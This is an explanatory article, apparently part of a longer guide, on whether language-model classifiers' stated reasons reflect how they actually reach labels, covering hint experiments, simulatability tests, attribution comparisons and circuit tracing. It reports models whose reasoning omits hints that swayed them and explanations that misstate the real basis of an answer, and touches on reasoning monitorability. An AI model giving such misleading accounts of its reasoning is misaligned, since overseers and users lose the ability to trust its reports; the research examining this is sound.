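The format of a response can obscure whether the rationale could have affected the label. In *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems* (Kong, Youssef and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o labelled messages on industrial networks "normal" or "critical". Each response contained a label, a confidence value and a one-sentence rationale, in that order. The prompt told GPT-4o to work through several reasoning steps before deciding, but also to output only the required fields. GPT-4o therefore wrote no reasoning before the label, and the rationale came too late to affect it.

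Asking for reasons can also change the label. *From Plausible to Actionable* cites evidence that asking a model for an explanation affects how accurately it classifies. If a researcher labels 5,000 abstracts without asking for reasons, then reruns one with "explain your decision" added to the prompt, she is explaining a slightly different classifier from the one that produced her data.

### A fixed label and the question "Why?"

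Spin is reporting that makes a trial's results look better than they are. One form is outcome switching, in which a trial sets out to measure one primary outcome but reports another. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) tested four small open models on judging whether pairs of outcomes matched. For example, "a reduction in depression" and "GDS scores" match because the GDS is a depression scale for older people. The best combination of three models judged about 90% of 2,496 pairs correctly.

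The software labels an item by reading the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the model's first token, converting them to a score between 0 and 1, and comparing the score with a threshold, so the models in this system do not write out their answers. To get an explanation, the researchers inserted the label into the conversation as if the model had replied with it, then asked, "Why? Explain your answer." For the depression pair, the model OLMo replied that the GDS is a well-known tool for assessing depression in elderly people, so the outcomes match.

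Ajdovec and colleagues judged more than half of the explanations valuable and found invented content in about one in ten. They assessed the explanations by reading them, which measures plausibility, and did not test any against the model's behaviour.

The threshold makes faithfulness especially doubtful here. With the first version of the prompt, OLMo's threshold was 0.1. If OLMo gives "Yes" a probability of 20% and "No" 80%, the pair still gets the label "similar", and the conversation then shows OLMo answering "Yes". OLMo therefore has to explain an answer that it rated a quarter as likely as "No". A faithful explanation would have to mention the threshold, which is outside the model. With a majority vote, a model could also have to explain a label that it had voted against.

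The four models are old and have at most 8 billion parameters. A larger model would probably invent less, but the same problem would remain if a threshold chose the label. One check would be to insert the opposite label and ask the same question. If the explanation for "No" is as fluent as the one for "Yes", the model's explanations are justifications for whatever label the conversation contains.

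### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Reasoning written before the label can at least influence it. The best-known evidence against trusting such reasoning comes from experiments in which researchers add a hint to the prompt that should not affect the answer, confirm that it does, and then check whether the reasoning mentions it.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) tested whether GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 would mention hints that influenced their answers. The test used 13 sets of reasoning problems and two kinds of hint. In one, the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt was "(A)". In the other, the user suggested a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by up to 36 percentage points as the models followed the hints. Of 426 explanations that supported the answer the hint pointed to, only one mentioned the hint.

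Companies later trained reasoning models to write long chains of thought before answering. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with and without one of six kinds of hint, such as a user's suggestion or an answer concealed in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25% of cases on average, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%.

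Both results concern models that their makers have since replaced, and the method has become less informative. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) points out that newer models follow planted hints less often, which leaves fewer cases to examine. A model that ignores planted hints may still omit whatever did influence it. The paper quotes Anthropic's 2025 documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company conceded that it had no viable dedicated test of whether the model's reasoning was faithful. OpenAI's September 2026 reporting on GPT-6 Astra concerns a related property, monitorability, which is how well an overseer can detect misbehaviour by reading the model's reasoning. Reasoning can serve that purpose without listing every influence on a label.

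### Predicting the model's other answers

Mayne and colleagues propose a test that does not need the model to fall for anything. If an explanation reveals how a model decides, someone who reads it should be better at predicting the model's answers to similar questions. The test has four steps:

1. A reference model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. A second model, the predictor, sees the question, the answer and a similar question, and predicts how the reference model will answer the similar one.
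3. The predictor makes the same prediction again, this time with the explanation.
4. The reference model answers the similar question, which shows whether each prediction was right.

The result is the normalised simulatability gain, or NSG. If Acc is the share of correct predictions, then

$$\text{NSG}=\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with explanation}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{without explanation}}}{1-\text{Acc}_{\text{without explanation}}}$$

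For GPT-5.2, the explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 72.5% to 82.05%. Without the explanations, the predictors were wrong 27.5% of the time, so the NSG is 9.55 / 27.5, or about 0.35. An NSG of 1 would mean perfect prediction, 0 means the explanations did not help, and a negative value means they made the predictions worse.

This test can catch a misleading explanation that sufficiency misses, such as "contains both words" for the either-word model. A predictor who reads that explanation will wrongly expect the model to exclude the abstract if "placebo" is removed. But the test reveals this error only if the similar questions include an abstract with just one of the words.

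Mayne and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of questions from each of seven datasets. Six were tables, covering heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, staff leaving a company, income, and sales of bank deposits. They turned the records in these tables into short descriptions. The seventh dataset, Moral Machines, consists of dilemmas about self-driving cars. For the tables, the second question in each pair described a real record that differed from the first in at most two features. Using real records avoids impossible cases, such as a woman in her thirties who went through menopause after forty.

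They tested 18 reference models and averaged the results over five predictors: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-32B, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The explanations helped for every reference model, with an NSG between 11% and 37%. The last column of the table gives the share of cases in which all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation.

| Reference model | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | NSG | All five predictors wrong |
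|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

The very small models did worst, but among the commercial models, larger ones did not reliably give better explanations. The experiment randomly varied whether the explanation came before or after the answer, so these figures combine both orders. For the Qwen 3 models, the researchers also gave predictors the raw chain of thought in place of the explanation, and it helped less, possibly because it averaged 722 words while the explanation averaged 135.

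Some of the gain comes from correcting a bias in the predictors, which predicted a change of answer too often when they had no explanation. The three open-weight predictors wrongly predicted a change in 30% to 39% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, and the explanations roughly halved these errors. Any text that firmly supports the original answer might have this effect, even if unfaithful. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash started with less of this bias, and explanations raised their accuracy by only about 5 points, compared with 11 or 12 for the others. They made predictions for fewer pairs, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that self-explanations help a capable reader less than the headline figures imply.

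### Explanations borrowed from other models

To test whether any sensible explanation would work as well, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one by a model from a different family (a line of related models, such as GPT-5 or Gemma 3) that had given the same answer. In one case where the source mattered, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation was mainly that she had joined recently, while Claude's was mainly that her salary was low and her job entry-level for her age and education. The second question described a similar employee with more education and a longer time at the company. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, while Claude predicted that she would leave. All five predictors correctly predicted each model's second answer when given that model's own explanation, and got both wrong when given the other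 model's.

The difference was much smaller over the whole dataset. For the three strongest models from each family, self-explanations gave an NSG of 30% to 36%, depending on the family, and borrowed explanations gave 28% to 33%. The advantage of a model's own explanation was between 1.7 and 4.3 points and was statistically significant in every family, including Gemma 3, whose models do not write a separate chain of thought that could have supplied the extra information.

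Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The small advantage of self-explanations over borrowed ones supports this, but explanations from another model, which had no such knowledge, gave about nine-tenths of the gain. They also claim that self-explanations contain information that nobody could derive from the model's inputs and outputs, which the experiment does not show. The other model was explaining its own answer and had no record of how the reference model behaves. An outsider who had studied a few hundred of the reference model's answers might have produced equally useful explanations.

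### One explanation among thousands

Someone who has to defend a single label cannot rely on the average gain. Even when given GPT-5.2's explanations, the predictors were wrong about 18% of the time, and the average does not show which explanations misled them.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors are wrong after reading it. This happened in roughly 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. This rate probably overstates the harm somewhat, because the definition includes cases where the predictors would have been wrong without the explanation.

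GPT-5.2's answer to a traffic dilemma is an example. A self-driving car with failed brakes can continue into a barrier, killing the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue. One reason it gave was that "maintaining the current trajectory (when braking is unavailable) is generally preferred over swerving". When the researchers swapped only the genders, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. A reader who believed the explanation would have expected it to continue again. Both choices spared the women, but the explanation does not mention gender. Each model answered each question only once, so the reversal could be due to chance, but Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation and reversed its choice in the same way.

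A second case is closer to ordinary classification. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married woman in an executive job earned more than $50,000 in 1994. Its explanation gave her occupation as the dominant factor and did not mention race or marital status. For a Black, divorced woman with an otherwise identical record, it predicted that she did not earn more than $50,000. Race and marital status changed together, so the pair does not show which one mattered. Across the income dataset as a whole, misleading explanations were no more common when race, sex or age changed than when they stayed the same. That result is reassuring about the model's general behavior, but it does not make this particular explanation reliable.

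The average also varies with the task. It was 43% on the diabetes data and 6% on the traffic dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B's explanations made the predictions worse (an NSG of −30%). In a smaller test on written questions about social stereotypes, Qwen3-32B reached 9% and Gemma 3 27B reached 3%. None of the datasets involved screening abstracts, so a researcher who screens them has no figure for her task.

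The model's stated confidence may indicate how useful its explanation of a single item is. Explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 12 points when the reference model reported high confidence and by 4.5 points when it reported low confidence. But stated confidence does not indicate whether the label is right. On the datasets with known answers, the models were correct in 57% of high-confidence cases and 68% of the rare low-confidence ones.

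### Whether the tests suit self-explanations

*From Plausible to Actionable*, a position paper from July 2026, makes a more basic objection, which is that the existing tests of faithfulness do not suit self-explanations. It gives three reasons:

- The same prompt can produce different labels on different runs.
- Small changes in wording or punctuation can alter a label. Two inputs that look almost identical to a person may not be similar for the model.
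- A model may keep its label after the tester deletes the relevant words, because it falls back on what it learned in training. It may also refuse to answer if the deletion has made the text unnatural.

The paper does not discuss simulatability, so it is not a direct reply to Mayne and colleagues, but its first two objections also apply to their method. Mayne and colleagues measured the effect of random variation for two models. A perfect predictor of each model's most common answer would have reached an NSG of 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B, while the actual figures were about 36% and 35%. Randomness therefore accounts for some, but not most, of the shortfall. They also reworded the prompt for Qwen3-32B, for example by addressing the model as a cardiologist instead of a diagnosis assistant, and the NSG stayed between 26% and 30%. The average was therefore stable, though individual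 labels could still have changed.

The objection to deletion does not make testing pointless. *From Plausible to Actionable* itself concedes that if an explanation credits certain words and the label stays the same without them, this can count as evidence that the explanation is unfaithful. The inference can fail when a second word is enough to keep the label, as the either-word model shows, so there is good reason to repeat runs and test combinations of words.

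The paper also argues that a model writes its explanation by the same process as its label, with no record of how it reached that label. The small advantage of self-explanations over borrowed ones is some evidence against the strictest form of this view. The paper proposes treating self-explanations as arguments for a person to assess. If a model excludes an abstract and explains that the patients were not randomised, a reviewer can check the abstract for randomisation, whatever the label depended on. This helps her decide whether the label is right, but she still doesn't know why the model chose it. The paper accepts that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

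### Stated reasons beside SHAP values

Another approach compares a model's answers about features with the results of an attribution method. AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, used four open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters to predict company bankruptcies, loan repayments and the expiry of financial licences. They asked each model whether each feature would have a positive, neutral or negative impact, then computed SHAP values for 250 cases per dataset and checked whether those values rose or fell with the feature.

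Average agreement ranged from 25% for Qwen-2.5-7B to 57% for Gemma-2-9B, where guessing would give 33%. Asking the models to add a short rationale raised every model's average, but agreement fell in 4 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset.

These numbers are weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than they appear. The researchers asked about features in general, in a separate prompt, so no answer explained an actual prediction. They also worded the question ambiguously, asking what impact a feature would have "on the classification task". A model could reasonably answer "positive" for any feature that helps with the task, even one that makes bankruptcy less likely. AlMarri and colleagues suggest instead that the models responded to the associations of feature names such as "profit". SHAP values also depend on the baseline. The disagreement shows that a stated direction cannot replace a SHAP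 value, but it does not show which of the two describes the model better.

Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, compared DeepSeek-R1's explanations with the words that a simple linear classifier used as evidence. DeepSeek-R1 labelled film reviews, news items and encyclopedia entries and gave its reasons in the same response. When its label was right, its explanation tended to mention words that the linear classifier also counted as evidence for that label. When its label was wrong, the explanation mentioned more words that the classifier counted against it. Patil acknowledges that agreement with the classifier, a separate model, does not measure faithfulness to DeepSeek-R1. On the news items, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy was 84.8% after the classifier's top supporting words were deleted, against 85.4% after random words were deleted. Those words may have been good evidence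 for the topic without DeepSeek-R1 needing them.

Language models are more dependable when they only put an existing attribution into words. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, asked GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to explain the decisions of separate credit-risk models. When given a ranking of the features, computed with SHAP or from the credit-risk model's coefficients, the language models almost always kept the right top features. When they had to produce the ranking themselves, it generally agreed poorly with the computed one. A bank that uses a language model to write its explanations therefore still needs to compute the attribution, and any faults in the attribution will carry over to the text.

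### Training a model to name the right word

Training might bring a model's stated reasons closer to its behaviour, but nobody has a set of true explanations to train on. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, made approximate ones. For each text, they replaced one word at a time with a marker and measured how far the probability of the model's label fell, which amounts to the comprehensiveness of that single word. The word with the largest fall became the target explanation. They trained two versions of Tulu-2, an open model built on Llama 2, on 50,000 such examples. Depending on the version of the training, the model had to name the word, hide it, or replace it so that the label would change.

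To test the result, Doi and colleagues edited new texts according to the model's explanation and counted how often the label flipped. On tweets labelled positive or negative, hiding the word that the smaller model named flipped 12% of the labels before training and 30% afterwards. The flip rate rose in 15 of the 18 combinations of model, task and type of explanation, and fell in the other three. When the smaller model named words in news items, for example, the rate fell from 25% to 20%. They report that the improvement carried over to explanations of several words and to types of explanation that the training had not covered.

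A score of 30% is close to the most that this test allows. Hiding even the most influential word flipped only 34% of the smaller model's labels on a sample of the training tweets. So in most tweets, probably no single word would have flipped the label, and an explanation could name the most important word and still fail. The training also hid words, as the test does, so the model may have learned which deletions change its label without getting better at explaining anything else. A researcher who rents a commercial model cannot retrain it this way, but its provider can, and some developers have experimented with rewarding models for truthful reports about themselves.

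### Rerunning the classifier on the cited evidence

A researcher without access to a model's training can still check the evidence the model cites. Kong and colleagues did this for GPT-4o's labels on industrial network messages. They reduced each message to a short string of fields, such as its direction, function code and the time since the previous message. After GPT-4o chose a label, they gave it the string and the label in a second prompt and asked it to copy out the fields that supported the label and suggest one edit that would reverse it. They then reran the original classifier on three altered strings.

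| Altered input | Result |
|---|---|
| only the cited fields | label stayed the same in 95.6% of cases |
| everything except the cited fields | label flipped in 73.2% of cases |
| the model's suggested edit | label flipped in 23.4% of cases |

GPT-4o was much better at identifying relevant fields than at predicting which edit would change its label. The same model had been far more successful at rewriting short product reviews in a study by Tan and colleagues, but here it could make only one edit to each network message, and the code numbers in those messages have no obvious opposites.

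The second row of the table combines labels with very different results. Removing the cited fields flipped 95.3% of the "critical" labels but only 44.2% of the "normal" ones. A message can be labelled "critical" because of one suspicious code, so deleting that code changes the label. A "normal" label is given largely because the message contains nothing suspicious, which deleting fields cannot change. Similarly, in abstract screening, "include" may depend on the word "randomised", which a researcher can delete, but "exclude" often depends on the lack of such a word. To test that explanation, she has to add the missing evidence and see whether the label changes to "include".

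The messages were also very short, so removing two or three fields took away much of the input. GPT-4o's reported confidence fell by an average of 0.08 with one field missing, 0.15 with two and 0.20 with three. There was no comparison in which random fields were removed, so some of the flips may have come from losing part of the message, whichever fields were removed.

For a single abstract, a researcher can repeat the first two checks with two more calls, plus a few that delete random phrases of the same length. Kong and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o costs $0.42 to $1.42 per thousand short classifications, so even a dozen reruns of a longer text would be cheap. If the label stays the same with only the cited sentences, changes without them, and stays the same after the random deletions, she has evidence that it depended on those sentences. Because this evidence comes from the reruns,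 it would be just as good if she had picked the sentences herself.

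## Tracing the decision inside the model

Rerunning a classifier on edited text can show that a label depended on a sentence, but not how the model used it. A researcher needs the model's weights and its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a particular input, to find that out.

The either-word model shows what this access adds. Let *a* be 1 if "randomised" is present and 0 if it is not, and let *b* do the same for "placebo". Two small networks could both produce the model's output:

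$$f_1=a+b-\max(0,\;a+b-1)\qquad f_2=1-\max(0,\;1-a-b)$$

No edit to the text can distinguish the two networks, but anyone who can read the activations can see which one is running. Each network computes one intermediate value, the result of the max. For the abstract with both words, this value is 1 in the first network, which adds up the evidence and subtracts the double count, and 0 in the second, which checks whether both words are missing.

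A language model has many intermediate values, called activations, and a single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for internal features, which are patterns in the activations that correspond to something a person can name, such as pregnancy or the state of Texas. These differ from the input features that attribution methods score, such as words, pixels and table columns.

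### Reading a concept and changing it

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as its input. To build one for "this trial used a placebo", a researcher collects the activations for abstracts with and without a placebo and fits a formula such as

$$p=\sigma(w\cdot h+c)$$

where *h* is the list of activations, *w* and *c* are numbers learned from the examples, and σ converts the result to a probability. If the probe is accurate on new abstracts, the activations contain information about placebos. The label may still not depend on it, because a model also represents things that it does not need for the task.

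A model's activations can represent something unrelated to the text it is writing. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying out a sentence about a crooked painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", they could read "orange" from the model's activations.

To learn whether a label depended on a concept, a researcher has to change the activations that carry the concept, run the rest of the model, and see whether the label changes. This resembles deleting a word from the abstract, but it can also target a concept that the text never mentions. The researcher still has to find the right activations. If "placebo" and "randomised" always occur together in the training examples for a "placebo" probe, the probe may learn to detect the activations for "randomised"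 instead. Removing those activations could then change the label even if it doesn't depend on the concept of a placebo.

Gurnee and colleagues read concepts with a method they call the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that an activation tends to make the model produce, now or later. For each layer ℓ, they calculate how a small change in the activations at one token would affect the final layer at that token and every later one. They average the result over 1,000 prompts:

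$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t$$

Multiplying an activation by this matrix and then applying the model's final word-scoring step gives a ranked list of words. The averaging is meant to separate the model's general readiness to produce a word from its use of the concept in one prompt.

They also tested whether the concepts in these readings affected the model's answers. When they asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it, "Soccer" was high on the list just before the answer. They replaced the soccer component of the activations with an equal rugby component, and the model answered "Rugby".

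Gurnee and colleagues split the activation pattern for each concept into a part made from a few of the lens's word directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the pattern's variance. Yet swapping that part for another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder, scaled to the same size, did so in 5%. A probe trained on the remainder might therefore detect the concept well and still reveal almost nothing about the answer. But the experiment tested naming a concept, so the proportions could differ for a label such as "exclude".

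A concept can also influence the output without appearing in the lens's list of top words. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage whose next word had to be in the past tense. When they asked only for the next word, the model used the right tense, but "past" never appeared in the list. It did appear when they asked the model when the events took place.

Suppose "placebo" ranks high in the lens just before a model marks an abstract "include". If swapping "placebo" for "survey" in the activations flips the label, that is evidence that the label depended on the concept. If a concept is missing from the list, the model may still have used it. In its basic form, the lens covers only concepts that the model can write as a single token, which excludes most technical phrases, and its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly unintelligible.

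Activation-to-text systems can use a second language model to describe activations in whole sentences, which can express relations that a list of words cannot, such as "the control group received a placebo". But the second model might write what is usually true of such abstracts, whether or not the activations encode it, so its description needs to be tested by intervention, just as a probe does.

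### Building an attribution graph

Probes and lenses pick out individual concepts. An attribution graph is an attempt to show how those concepts combine, from the prompt to one token of the output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed the version described here in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), using an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024.

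Both models are transformers, which alternate between two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information from one token to another, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) process the information at each token. The method has six steps:

1. Replace the MLPs. The researchers train a substitute, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the MLPs' outputs using internal features, with a penalty for using many at once. The largest one for Haiku had 30 million internal features, of which an average of 235 were active at each token.
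2. Match the prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and hold its attention patterns fixed, so that each token draws on the others exactly as it did in that run. They also add an error term wherever the substitute's output differs from the original's.
3. Compute the effects. They calculate how much each active internal feature, input token and error term contributes directly to each later internal feature and to the output.
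4. Prune. They keep only the parts with the most influence on the output.
5. Label and group. They look at texts that activate each internal feature, give it a name, and combine those with similar roles.
6. Intervene. They suppress or activate a group in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

With attention fixed, the direct effects in step 3 are simple products. If internal feature *s* has activation *a*<sub>*s*</sub> and a connection of weight *w*<sub>*s→t*</sub> to a later internal feature *t*, its contribution is

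$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

The contributions arriving at *t* add up to its total input. The pruning step also has to count indirect effects. It ignores the signs of the contributions, rescales those arriving at each point so that they add up to 1, and puts them in a matrix *N*. The influence along every possible path is then

$$B=N+N^2+N^3+\cdots=(I-N)^{-1}-I$$

If one internal feature supplies half the input of a second, and the second supplies 40% of the output's input, that path has a strength of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Because this calculation ignores the signs of the contributions, a feature that pushed against the label can remain after pruning as easily as one that pushed for it. The reader has to check the original contributions to tell them apart.

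The error terms in step 2 make the substitute's output identical to the original model's for this prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two work the same way. The graph remains a hypothesis until step 6.

### One medical answer, step by step

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to a medical question in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They told Claude 3.5 Haiku about a 32-year-old woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, blood pressure of 162/98 and mildly raised liver enzymes. They then asked which other symptom a doctor should ask about if the doctor could ask about only one. The model's most likely answer was "visual disturbances", and another likely one was "proteinuria" (protein in the urine).

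Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt did not contain that word, but internal features that respond to it in other texts were active. In the graph, the patient's pregnancy contributed by far the most to these features, followed by her blood pressure and then her other symptoms. The preeclampsia features in turn activated others for visual problems and proteinuria. A weaker set of features represented disorders of the bile system, such as an inflamed gallbladder, which could also explain the pain.

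Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed the preeclampsia group in the original model. The internal features for other symptoms of preeclampsia became less active, and the model's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of the bile disorders.

Deleting "at 30 weeks gestation" from the prompt might have shown that the answer depended on the pregnancy, but not that the model reached the answer through preeclampsia. The intervention tests that intermediate step. The new answer fits the other diagnosis in the graph, which makes the result more convincing, because a general disruption of the model would have been less likely to produce that answer.

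However, the suppressed group included internal features that respond to discussions of preeclampsia's symptoms as well as to the condition. Suppressing them may have removed "visual disturbances" partly by removing the symptom directly, so the test does not fully isolate the effect of a diagnosis. It also leaves the first half of the chain untested, and checking the claim that pregnancy mattered most would require a separate intervention or, more simply, a rerun with the mention of pregnancy deleted.

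In a less clear case, a 45-year-old man had fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model suggested asking about chest pain. Its written rationale gave sensible medical reasons, including that chest pain would make the case more urgent. The graph contained features for heart failure, which received input from his swollen ankles and breathlessness. It also contained features for acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart), but these received only weak input from any symptom in the prompt. Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether the model was using chest pain to distinguish between the two conditions or whether the danger of acute coronary syndrome had influenced its answer.

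In a simpler case, Ameisen and colleagues could compare the model's explanation with its computation. Haiku correctly gave 95 as the sum of 36 and 59. When they asked how, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. That method is correct, but the graph showed that the model had instead used two parallel paths, one estimating the sum and the other finding its last digit. When the researchers suppressed the internal features for the 6, the answer became 98. Only the last digit changed, as the two-path account predicts.

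### What the graphs leave out

These examples are successes because Lindsey and colleagues chose to publish cases where the method had found something interesting. They estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then revealed only a small part of the mechanism. The one-quarter figure is their impression, not a measured success rate.

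The substitute only approximates the original model. Its average reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Haiku. Without the error terms, the best substitute for the 18-layer model chose the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it included only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

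Error terms can hide the part of the computation that matters. Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled capitals and misspellings, but the graph for the scrambled words consisted almost entirely of error terms, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace how the model had recognised the request. They suggest that the substitute works poorly on text so unlike what it normally processes. A clinic's abbreviations or a damaged export file might cause a similar problem.

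Pruning the graph loses more information. For one prompt about an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues report how much of the input to important internal features still came from identifiable sources after pruning. The score was 0.87 with 236 points in the graph, 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27. A graph small enough for a co-author to follow may therefore omit much of what produced the label.

Fixing attention can hide why a model chose one option over another, which is especially relevant to classification. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in what year the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph for the answer "B" mainly showed internal features that are active on text following "(b)". It did not show how the model knew that 1945 was correct, because that information had determined which option the attention layers drew on. A separate investigation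 found three internal features that seem to mark the correct option, but much of the mechanism remained a guess.

A screening prompt that lists "(A) include" and "(B) exclude" has the same form. Prompts with worked examples may cause similar difficulty, since a model can copy a label from an earlier example. In a test of simple copying, the graph showed that the name "Sally" in the output came from "Sally" earlier in the text, but not why the model had attended to that earlier word.

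The graphs also omit inactive internal features. In the second network for the either-word model, the two words keep the intermediate value at 0. A graph of active parts would show no path from either word to "include", although deleting both words would flip the label. Ameisen and colleagues found a mechanism of this kind in Haiku, where features that respond to a famous name suppress those that lead it to decline a question. They can add inactive features to a graph, but they first need some idea of which ones to look for among millions.

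The intervention tests are weaker evidence than they may seem. On 20 prompts, the influence of one internal feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. Some of this agreement may come from the test's design, because direct effects are almost certain to match the graph when attention is fixed. The results for indirect effects and changes in the model's output are more informative. When Ameisen and colleagues compared the substitute model with the original more broadly, a change had similar effects in both models one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

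To change the output, the researchers often had to set internal features to negative multiples of their original values rather than to zero. They also tended to choose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. Activations pushed that far may be unlike any the model normally produces, a weakness these tests share with removal tests. Such an effect shows that the features can influence the output, but is less clear evidence of how much they did so in the original run.

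Reading the graphs is also slow. The researchers took a few hours to understand one, even for prompts of only tens of words, and a pruned graph often has hundreds of points and tens of thousands of connections. People have to name the internal features, and they make mistakes. In the addition study, Ameisen and colleagues at first thought one feature responded to sums ending in 5, when it actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They could correct this by testing every pair of numbers up to 99, but nobody can list every abstract that might activate a feature for "weak evidence".

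Each graph also covers only one output token. If a model writes only "include" or "exclude", one graph may be enough. If it reasons for 300 words first, the graph for the label can lead back to words the model wrote, and explaining those would require more graphs.

For the same reasons, failing to find something in a graph proves little. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method could easily miss a computation relevant to safety. Similarly, a graph that shows no path from a patient's race to a diagnosis is only weak evidence that race had no influence.

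### Who can run these methods

Every method in this section requires the model's activations, and most also require its weights. Usually, only the provider can use these methods on a closed commercial model such as Haiku.

Outsiders can use the methods on open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. Anthropic has released its circuit-tracing tools, and *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes the software. The *circuit-tracer* software computes and displays graphs and lets users intervene on internal features. It also works through Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' internal features. However, it needs a model for which someone has already trained transcoders.

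Training a substitute network can take a lot of computing time. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder on one H100, a data-centre chip, would take about 210 hours for the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's open Gemma 2 and 3,844 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version. Both models are small by current standards. The Jacobian lens does not need a substitute network, and the article *J-Space* reproduces a small example of it on an open model.

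A researcher who got her labels from a closed model could run the same abstract through an open model and trace how that model produced its label. The graph would explain only the open model's label, even if the two models gave the same label.

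## What changes when the classifier is a hosted service used for research

A hosted service is a model that runs on its provider's computers. Researchers send it text, usually through an API (an interface that lets one program send requests to another), and get a label back. The provider keeps the weights, can change the model without notice and can switch it off. All three restrict what anyone can find out about a label afterwards.

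### What the provider keeps

Besides the weights, many services withhold the probabilities behind their labels and any instructions or filters the provider has added. Users also can't change some settings. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5 does not let users set the temperature, which controls how random the output is.

The same model can behave differently in two of its provider's products. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) measured how consistently models repeated their answers to benchmark questions. For GPT 5.4 Thinking on WinoGrande, a test of ambiguous pronouns, reliability was 95.9% through the API and 77.5% in the chat product. On ARC, a set of school science questions, Claude and Gemini models were about as consistent in their chat products as through the API. A researcher who pasted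 her abstracts into a chat window should therefore run her tests there, even though the API is more convenient.

A hosted service rules out every explanation method that needs the weights. Methods that only alter the input and read the label still work, but some need many calls. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that explaining one prediction takes 500 additional calls with SHAP's default settings, 5,000 with LIME's, and none with the paper's own method.

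| Method | Possible with labels alone? | Extra calls for one item |
|---|---|---|
| gradients, Integrated Gradients, formal proofs, probes, attribution graphs | no | – |
| LIME | yes, but blind to changes in score that don't flip the label | about 5,000 |
| SHAP | yes, with the same limitation | about 500 |
| deletions, counterfactuals, flip rates | yes | from one to several hundred |
| self-explanation | yes | at most one, plus tests |
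| Rule of Thumb | yes | none |

Explaining one disputed abstract with SHAP, at 500 calls to a cheap model, may cost about a dollar. Explaining a dataset of 5,000 abstracts would take 2.5 million calls. Rawal and colleagues call the cost of SHAP and LIME prohibitive, which is fair at that scale.

### Explaining labels without requesting new ones

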